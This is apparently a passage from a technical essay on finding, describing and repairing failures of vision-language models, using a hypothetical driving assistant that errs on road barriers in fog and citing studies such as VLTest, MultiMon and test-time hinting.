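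Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. In one experiment, the new word stood for what the model, Gemma, rates as a good answer. When prompts asked for something "extremely" good in this sense, the answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's own rating, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The difference is modest. This was also the only one of their three experiments to use a concept taken from the model's own ratings, since the other two taught Gemma human concepts of length and variety.

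One objection to the paper's argument is that bigger models will come to share human concepts. The paper responds that adversarial examples will probably persist and that superhuman systems will have more concepts people lack. Another objection is that a longer description in existing words would be enough. The paper accepts that this may be possible but considers it cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time because the word "house" doesn't exist.

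The second objection is strong for failure descriptions. A driver would rather read ten familiar words than learn a new one, and a follow-up study suggests that familiar words often suffice. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, and asked Gemma to describe what each one meant. They then replaced each new word in the prompt with its description. On average, the new words moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the training examples, compared with 83% for the descriptions and 39% for the best single synonyms.

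In one clear exception, a new word that made Gemma use "like" very often had its full effect, but Gemma's description of the word had only 32% of that effect. Anyone could describe that habit in a few English words, so a model's poor description is weak evidence that no good one exists.

A word can also work between models without meaning anything useful to people. When asked for synonyms of a new word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut Gemma's average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. So when one language model writes new examples from another's description, a high success rate doesn't guarantee that a person could use the wording.

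Both studies used text-only language models, and people could already describe most of the concepts, so the studies don't establish that VLMs have failures beyond human vocabulary. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a model relies on but nobody can effectively translate. According to the paper, research into models' inner workings depends on the conjecture that few such concepts matter.

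The driving company could test whether a new word is useful. Suppose its engineers notice a dozen errors with a similar pattern of light on the road and name the pattern "glimmer". They could show ten people 20 examples and ask each person to sort 100 new images by whether they show it. If the ten largely agree, and the assistant often fails on the images they pick, "glimmer" is a useful description. If they disagree, the word is only a label for the images the engineers collected.

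### When the describing model has the same blind spot

Sometimes people can see and name a difference that the describing model misses. MultiMon, the system that Tong and colleagues built to find failures in CLIP's text encoder, relies on a second encoder to identify which sentences differ in meaning. If both encoders treat two sentences as alike, MultiMon discards the pair, so it can't find failures that the encoders share.

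In 2024, Tong and other researchers applied the same idea to images. Their benchmark, MMVP, contains questions about pairs of images that CLIP embeds similarly but people can tell apart. They found the pairs by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images.

Such pairs are a problem for any method that uses CLIP to describe the failures of a VLM that has a CLIP encoder. Suppose the assistant confuses raised and lowered barriers because its encoder gives them nearly the same embedding. CLIP would then match both to the same phrase, perhaps "a road barrier", so comparing the failures with the successes would not reveal the position of the arm.

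Even a describing model that is accurate on average can hide a failure if its mistakes fall in the wrong place. Suppose a captioning model misses the fog in 20 of the 200 foggy street images, which is only 10%. If 18 of those 20 are barrier images that the assistant also got wrong, and the other two are open roads, the counts change as follows:

| Caption | Images | Wrong answers | Failure rate | True failure rate |
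|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier and fog | 32 | 12 | 37.5% | 60% |
| Barrier, no fog | 118 | 28 | 23.7% | 10% |

The captions make fog look much less important than it is. If the same number of mistakes had been spread evenly over the foggy images, the failure rate for "barrier and fog" would have stayed near 60%.

How often this happens depends on how much models share weaknesses. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared which pictures gave unstable answers in five open models. The correlations between models ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, with the highest between two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. They measure shared instability rather than shared mistakes, but they support choosing a describing model or verifier from a different family.

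*VLTest* takes this precaution. Its judge, Llama 4 Maverick, is from a different family than any of the models it tests. *VLTest* also filters images with a version of CLIP instead of SigLIP, because two of the tested families use SigLIP encoders. This reduces the risk but does not remove it. When people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts, they found mistakes, including cases where the judge had missed that an alteration changed the right answer. A person can catch similar mistakes by comparing some of the original images with their captions before anyone relies on the description.

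### Failures that need both the picture and the question

A description of the picture can also be incomplete because the failure depends on how the question is worded. *VLTest* looks for such failures by testing four versions of each input: the original, one with only the picture altered, one with only the text altered, and one with both altered. It reports a joint failure if the model is right on the first three and wrong on the fourth, provided the right answer is the same for all four.

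In one example, a model correctly answered that some donuts were brown. It was still right when their shading shifted slightly, or when the question changed from "What color are the donuts?" to "Which color do these donuts have?" With both changes, it answered "yellow". A description of the failure that mentioned only the shading or only the wording would wrongly include cases the model got right.

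The check on the right answer matters because in 8.3% of the apparent joint failures in the main experiment, the two alterations together had changed the right answer, although neither did so alone. Counting these cases as failures would have marked the model wrong for responding to a real change.

Across eight VLMs and three kinds of task, *VLTest* found between 91 and 250 joint failures per 1,000 combinations tested. Like the results of other searches for failures, these counts don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B had 20 to 29% fewer joint failures than the 8B version, depending on the task.

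Some joint failures are simply two small effects added together. *VLTest* measures a model's preference for the right answer as a margin, which is positive when the right answer has a higher probability than the wrong one. If the effects add up, the margin with both changes should be

predicted margin = picture changed + text changed − original

Suppose the original margin is 2.0, changing the picture lowers it to 0.9, and changing the text lowers it to 0.8. Adding the two drops gives a predicted margin of −0.3, so the model should fail when both are changed, even though it passed each test separately. If each change alone left a margin of 1.5, the predicted margin would be 1.0, and a failure would mean that the two changes had interacted. In *VLTest*'s main experiment, 83.5% of the joint failures it could classify were additive and 16.5% were interactions.

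Additive failures may be easier to anticipate than those caused by an interaction. A tester who records margins can see that each change alone makes the model less certain, even if neither causes a wrong answer. The tester has to try the changes together to find an interaction.

Joint failures are still hard to put into words. *VLTest* sorted 180 of them by hand and classified 52 as errors in matching properties to objects and 46 as errors in spatial and other relations. Like skill labels, these categories don't identify which change of shading and which rewording together cause the error.

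The driving assistant always receives the same prompt, so this problem doesn't affect "barrier in fog". The company should record the exact prompt beside the description and repeat the test if it rewords the prompt.

### Reporting the errors that remain

Of the assistant's 80 errors, 50 (62.5%) occur on images that don't show barriers in fog. The company should publish this figure alongside the 60% failure rate for foggy barriers, because someone who hears only that the assistant "fails on barriers in fog" may assume that it is reliable elsewhere.

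When descriptions overlap, adding up the errors each one covers counts some errors twice. "Barrier" covers 40 of the assistant's 80 errors and "fog" covers 42, which adds up to 82. Thirty errors fall under both, so the two descriptions together cover 52 errors, or 65%.

Coverage also overstates how much a description explains. If the model failed on the 50 foggy-barrier images at the same 5.3% rate as on all the other images, it would still make about three errors. The description therefore accounts for about 27 extra errors, or 34% of the total, rather than 37.5%.

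The other 50 errors need to be sorted before anyone calls them indescribable. Suppose people check them and find that the verifier was wrong about five. On another 20, the assistant usually answers correctly when the picture is moved by a few pixels. It gets the remaining 25 wrong in every version. The company can collect new images similar to each of those 25 and test the assistant on them. If the assistant fails on most of the images similar to one error, the company has found a recurring failure that still lacks a description. If it handles nearly all of them, the original error was probably isolated. The 28 errors on images with neither a barrier nor fog may well be mostly isolated, since they are spread over 700 images.

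### Managing a failure without a description

A program can predict some failures that nobody can describe. *FailSAE* does this from a model's internal features, but a tester can also predict them from how stable the model's answers are. On the questions that Rosenfeld and colleagues studied in most detail, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 78.7% of the time overall, and 91% of the time when its answer stayed the same through every change to the picture and to the question's phrasing and language.

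They also used the stability of small open models to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. Gemini answered 82% of the questions correctly. The predictor identified 40% of those correct answers, and 92% of the answers it selected were right. Out of 100 answers, it would select about 36, of which about three would be wrong. About 15 of the other 64 (23%) would be wrong, so a person could check those 64 first. At the same precision, Gemini's own confidence identified only 21% of its correct answers.

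A serious limitation of stability is that it cannot reveal errors a model makes consistently, such as the 9% of errors among Qwen's fully stable answers. If the assistant wrongly brakes for a distant barrier in fog however the company shifts the picture, a predictor based on stability would treat the answer as safe. The predictor is best suited to the erratic errors that descriptions miss, so the company would need both the predictor and the descriptions.

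The company can also keep the failing examples, together with the question, the right answer and similar examples that the assistant handled well, and rerun the whole set after each update. *VLTest*'s groups of four inputs suit this because they show whether the model still handles each change separately. Keeping part of the set private prevents the developers from training on that part. Even if the new version passes, the old errors may have been specific to the old weights, and new ones may have replaced them.

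A predictor's results belong in the same report as the descriptions. Suppose a predictor flags 20 of the 50 errors outside "barrier in fog", along with 80 correct answers. The company could then report the 80 false alarms and three groups of errors: 30 with a description, 20 that it can predict but not describe, and 30 that it can neither describe nor predict.

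## Whether acting on the description reduces the failures

Once the driving company has a tested description, it can try to repair the assistant, for example by training it on more images of barriers in fog. This also tests the description further. If "barrier in fog" is right, errors should become much rarer on those images and change little elsewhere.

Retraining on the collected failures may lower the failure rate even when the description is wrong, so a lower rate isn't enough to show that the description is accurate. DASH repaired PaliGemma without using any description of the misleading pictures, and using *LADDER*'s hypotheses to repair a bird classifier worked no better than using Domino's groups, many of which had inaccurate names.

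### The comparison a repair needs

Suppose the company trains three copies of the assistant, each on 1,000 additional images with the right answers, and tests them on new images. These are the failure rates:

| Additional training images | Foggy barriers | Clear barriers | Other streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Random street images | 54% | 9% | 4% |
| Images that resemble the recorded failures | 34% | 10% | 5% |
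| Images ordered with the words "barrier in fog" | 22% | 10% | 5% |

The description accounts for 12 points of the 38-point drop in the failure rate, from 60% to 22%. Images chosen by resemblance alone lower the rate by 26 points, and random images lower it by 6. If the last two rows were equal, the description would have added nothing to the repair, although it might still make it easier to order new images.

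The test images must include foggy scenes where the car should stop. Otherwise, a copy of the model that had learned never to stop in fog would look like a success. A failed repair is harder to interpret, because the description may be right but the training may have been too short or the vision encoder may be too coarse.

The company should also rerun the unrepaired assistant. *ReplayRCA* (2026) judges diagnoses of software agents' failures by whether the suggested repair works. It discarded three failures that had looked systematic, because the agent succeeded in 60 to 80% of reruns without any repair. It is also possible to suggest a repair that works while knowing little about the cause. On tasks involving images, language models that can't see images suggested repairs about as well as the average model, because the repair was often just to open an image.

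### Repairing a classifier with text alone

The most direct way to test the words is to train on them and nothing else. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, did this with image classifiers built on CLIP embeddings. (They are a different team from the one behind GH-ESD.)

CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in two separate clusters, so it isn't obvious that a classifier trained on images could also handle text. But the offset between an image and its caption is nearly the same for every pair, and it is at right angles to the directions in which images differ from one another. If x is an image's embedding, y its caption's and g the offset, a linear classifier with weights W gives

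W · x = W · y + W · g

A constant offset can't help the classifier tell one class from another, so training that penalises large weights pushes W · g to zero. An image and its caption then get the same score. Suppose embeddings have entries for water, trees and whether the input is an image. A photograph of a duck on a lake has the embedding (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), and its caption has (0.8, 0.1, −0.5). A classifier with weights (1, −1, 0) gives both a score of 0.7.

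Real offsets vary somewhat. A linear classifier for 80 kinds of object gave matching predictions for photographs and their captions 96.4% of the time, but even an untrained classifier reached 86.4%. Subtracting each cluster's average from its members raised the agreement to 98.4%.

To find failures, Zhang and colleagues combined attributes from a list, such as species and places, into sentences, and recorded how much probability the classifier gave the right label. This needs no photographs of the failing combinations. They tried it on three classifiers with known gaps in their training:

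- In Waterbirds, 95% of the training birds appeared against their usual background.
- In FairFace, where the classifier labels faces as male or female, few of the training faces belonged to minority groups.
- In dSpritesV, a set of simple shapes, the classifier had seen only orange triangles and green squares.

| Combination | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
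| Landbird on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Black faces | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| White faces | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| Green triangle | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange square | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangle | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangle | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The bird predictions were close, but two of the four shape predictions were badly wrong. The training data had no pink triangles, so the paper counts them among the correctly identified failures, but the classifier recognised nearly all of them.

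For the repair, the researchers continued training on sentences about the failing combinations. The last column shows a classifier trained from scratch on all the sentences and no images:

| Waterbirds | Before | After repair | Sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 32.3% | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| Landbird on water | 65.2% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 95.5% | 97.0% | 90.2% |
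| Landbird on land | 99.8% | 98.9% | 94.4% |

A correct description should produce this pattern of large gains on the two failing groups and small changes elsewhere. The repair used no failed photographs, so they can't explain the gains. The results don't include a run with as many sentences about combinations that weren't failing. The sentences-only classifier did about as well on waterbirds on land, so singling out the failures may not have mattered much for that group. On FairFace, accuracy for Black faces rose only from 90.0% to 90.8%. The repair results don't cover dSpritesV, where training on the false predictions would have made a useful comparison.

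The method works only for classifiers built on a shared space for images and text, like CLIP's. Zhang and colleagues add that it works less well for properties that are hard to put into words, such as texture.

### Equal amounts of data for a VLM

For VLMs that answer in text, Yao, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Error-driven Data-efficient Large Multimodal Model Tuning*, come closest to the fair comparison. GPT-4o-mini read LLaVA-1.5's reasoning on questions it had got wrong, located the first faulty step and named the missing skill, such as "identifying the poles of a magnet". A search program then picked training examples that required those skills from a large general collection. The table gives the average accuracy over seven tasks:

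| How the program chose the examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| At random | 67.1% | 71.8% |
| By similarity to the task's questions | 69.4% | 71.6% |
| By the named missing skill | 71.6% | 73.8% |

Naming the skill worked best at both set sizes. But random examples alone gave 3.5 of the 8.0 points gained with the smaller set, and 8.2 of the 10.3 gained with the larger one.

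On two of the tasks, the researchers also searched with the text of the faulty step instead of the skill. With 10,000 examples, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.3% on furniture classification and from 77.7% to 69.8% on matching captions to pictures. The wording of the search therefore mattered, though the researchers had indexed the collection by skill, which favours a search phrased as a skill.

The descriptions didn't have to be very accurate. When GPT-4o-mini named the skill from a randomly chosen reasoning step, accuracy on the two tasks was only 0.7 and 3.5 points lower than with the full method. But in a check on 100 science questions, a random choice found the faulty step only 7% of the time, compared with 65% for the full method. Repair is evidently a lenient test of a description, since one that only gets the topic right can still retrieve useful examples.

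*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) reports that, in experiments with text classifiers, retraining on selected groups of failures worked better than retraining on failures selected one by one. This result supports grouping failures, but it doesn't support any particular name for a group.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, trained a VLM to write questions and alter pictures so that a target model would disagree with other models. Adding these questions and pictures to the training data of the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 raised its score on questions about diagrams from 76.0 to 85.3, above the 28-billion version's 84.6. But the comparison model was trained only on the original data, and the additions made the training set up to twice as large. The gain could therefore come from quantity as well as from targeting, which can make it weaker evidence than a smaller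 gain from a controlled comparison. The labels came from agreement among several VLMs, so the small model may also have learned from better ones.

### A loop that rewrites its hypotheses

*VisionPsy-Nano* began with 13 hypotheses about the weaknesses of a VLM with 460 million parameters. A much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, then ran 300 rounds of tests. In each round, it wrote up to four questions about each of 21 pictures, aimed at suspected weaknesses. It then graded the small model's answers and revised the list of hypotheses based on the latest failures.

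By the end, it had rewritten all 13 hypotheses. For example, a general statement about misreading numbers became a list of specific confusions, such as reading "35%" as "39". It had also added 24 new weaknesses, all by round 51. Testers have known about some of these for years, such as miscounting in cluttered scenes, but others are harder to guess, such as misreading stem-and-leaf plots.

The search could rewrite a hypothesis without testing it. The larger model never asked a question aimed at one of the original 13 hypotheses, that the small model is weak at geometry and multi-step mathematics, so that hypothesis's disappearance from the search is little evidence of whether it was true. The small model got 78% of the marked answers at least partly wrong, but the questions targeted its weak spots.

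The small model's average score on 17 benchmarks rose from 54.9 to 62.3. General training before the loop ran accounts for 6.4 of those 7.4 points, and the stage based on the diagnosed weaknesses for the other 1.0. The makers also compared the best version trained on diagnosed failures with the best one trained on random data of the same size:

| Training data | Documents | Perception | Reasoning | Instructions |
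|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.9 | 61.7 | 51.8 | 65.3 |
| Random | 70.3 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 64.5 |
| Diagnosed failures | 72.5 | 61.9 | 51.9 | 65.2 |

The paper reports that diagnosis did best in all four areas, but only the result for documents is a clear improvement on the starting point. Even that improvement can't be attributed to the descriptions, because the diagnosed set contained explanations and new questions written by the larger model, which may have been better teaching material. Separating the effect of the descriptions from the effect of this material would take a third version, trained on the same failures without the descriptions.

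The repair for repetition was more clear-cut. One of the original hypotheses was that the small model sometimes repeats a phrase until it runs out of space. The earlier training had increased the number of long answers that did this from 4 of 395 to 17. The makers then trained the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that ended properly and one that looped. The count fell to 1, while the benchmark average stayed at 62.3. It probably helped that the description left little room for error, since a simple program can detect repetition.

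### Putting the description in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a commercial model can still tell it what to watch for. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* examined this with three small commercial VLMs and about 17,000 multiple-choice questions on photographs. After reading through errors, the researchers drew up their 12 categories:

- recognition
- attributes attached to the wrong object
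- counting
- spatial relations
- reading text
- charts and tables
- calculation
- outside knowledge
- logic and negation
- hallucination
- answer format
- other

GPT-5 then labelled each error, with the right answer and the model's own reasoning in view.

When two models missed the same question, their errors got the same label 71 to 76% of the time. But both models missed only about a third of the questions that either missed. GPT-5 was also given the same picture, question and right answer when it labelled each error, so its label may describe the question more than the mistake. An error on a "How many" question may be labelled "counting" whether the model miscounted people or mistook a statue for a person. Some agreement also comes from chance. If 60% of errors were labelled "recognition", 20% "counting" and 20% "knowledge", two random errors would match 44% of the time. Having people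 label a sample independently would show how meaningful the categories are.

The same doubt applies to predicting the category from the picture and question alone. A small classifier ranked GPT-5's label first for 50 to 66% of errors and in the top two for 73 to 78%. For GPT-5 Nano, its first choice matched that label 66% of the time overall but only 31% when every category counted equally, so it did much better on common labels than on rare ones.

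The hints are more specific than the categories. GPT-5 wrote them for the training questions, knowing the answers but under orders not to reveal them, and a small VLM learned from the hints that worked. In one test question, Claude 4.5 Haiku took three people in a fire engine for firefighters. The hint was to check whether they wore uniforms or casual summer clothes, and the model changed its answer to "visitors". The table shows accuracy on 1,145 test questions:

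| Addition to the prompt | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.3% | 82.9% | 84.4% |
| List of all 12 categories | 75.6% | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5's label for the error | 76.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Hint from the small VLM, untrained | 79.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| Hint from the small VLM, trained | 84.3% | 90.6% | 88.1% |

In the third row, the models received the label on questions they had previously got wrong and an instruction to think step by step on the rest. Even this unrealistic help lowered Haiku's accuracy. A category such as "spatial relations" is evidently too vague to act on. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that text models did worse with a bare list of error categories than with written advice and examples.

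Hints can also spoil right answers. If B is the original accuracy, R the share of errors corrected and H the share of right answers spoiled, then

change in accuracy = (1 − B) × R − B × H

The hints corrected 49.4% of Haiku's wrong answers (R) and spoiled 6.0% of its right ones (H). In 1,000 questions, they would correct about 107 errors and cause 47 new ones. In the 40 spoiled answers the researchers examined, the most common problem was a hint that drew attention to something prominent but irrelevant. Stronger models gained less. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 already scored at least 90%, and each improved by less than one percentage point.

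### Warnings and limits on use

The driving company can also leave the assistant as it is and change when people rely on it. The original 1,000 images show what each wording would cover:

| Wording | Images covered | Errors among them | Right answers among them | Failure rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier in fog | 50 | 30 | 20 | 5.3% |
| Barrier | 150 | 40 | 110 | 4.7% |
| Fog | 200 | 42 | 158 | 4.8% |
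| Barrier or fog | 300 | 52 | 248 | 4.0% |

Drivers will learn to ignore a warning unless it is based on a description with a high failure rate. Three in five warnings about barriers in fog would be justified, but only about one in five warnings about fog in general would be. Predictors that work without a description also raise many false alarms. The one in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* caught 52 to 76% of errors, but only 25 to 43% of its alarms were correct. A warning that relies on the assistant to detect the barrier will also fail whenever fog makes the assistant miss the barrier.

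A ban has to use conditions that people can check before they set out. A driver can see that it is foggy but can't know whether there will be a barrier on the way, so the company would have to ban driving in fog altogether. That would avoid 42 errors but also lose 158 right answers. The ban should also cover borderline conditions such as light mist until the company has tested them, because a needless restriction is usually less harmful than a crash.

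The cause of the failures matters less for a ban on driving in fog than for a repair. But if the cause is low contrast, the ban would still let the assistant drive at dusk, when contrast can also be low.
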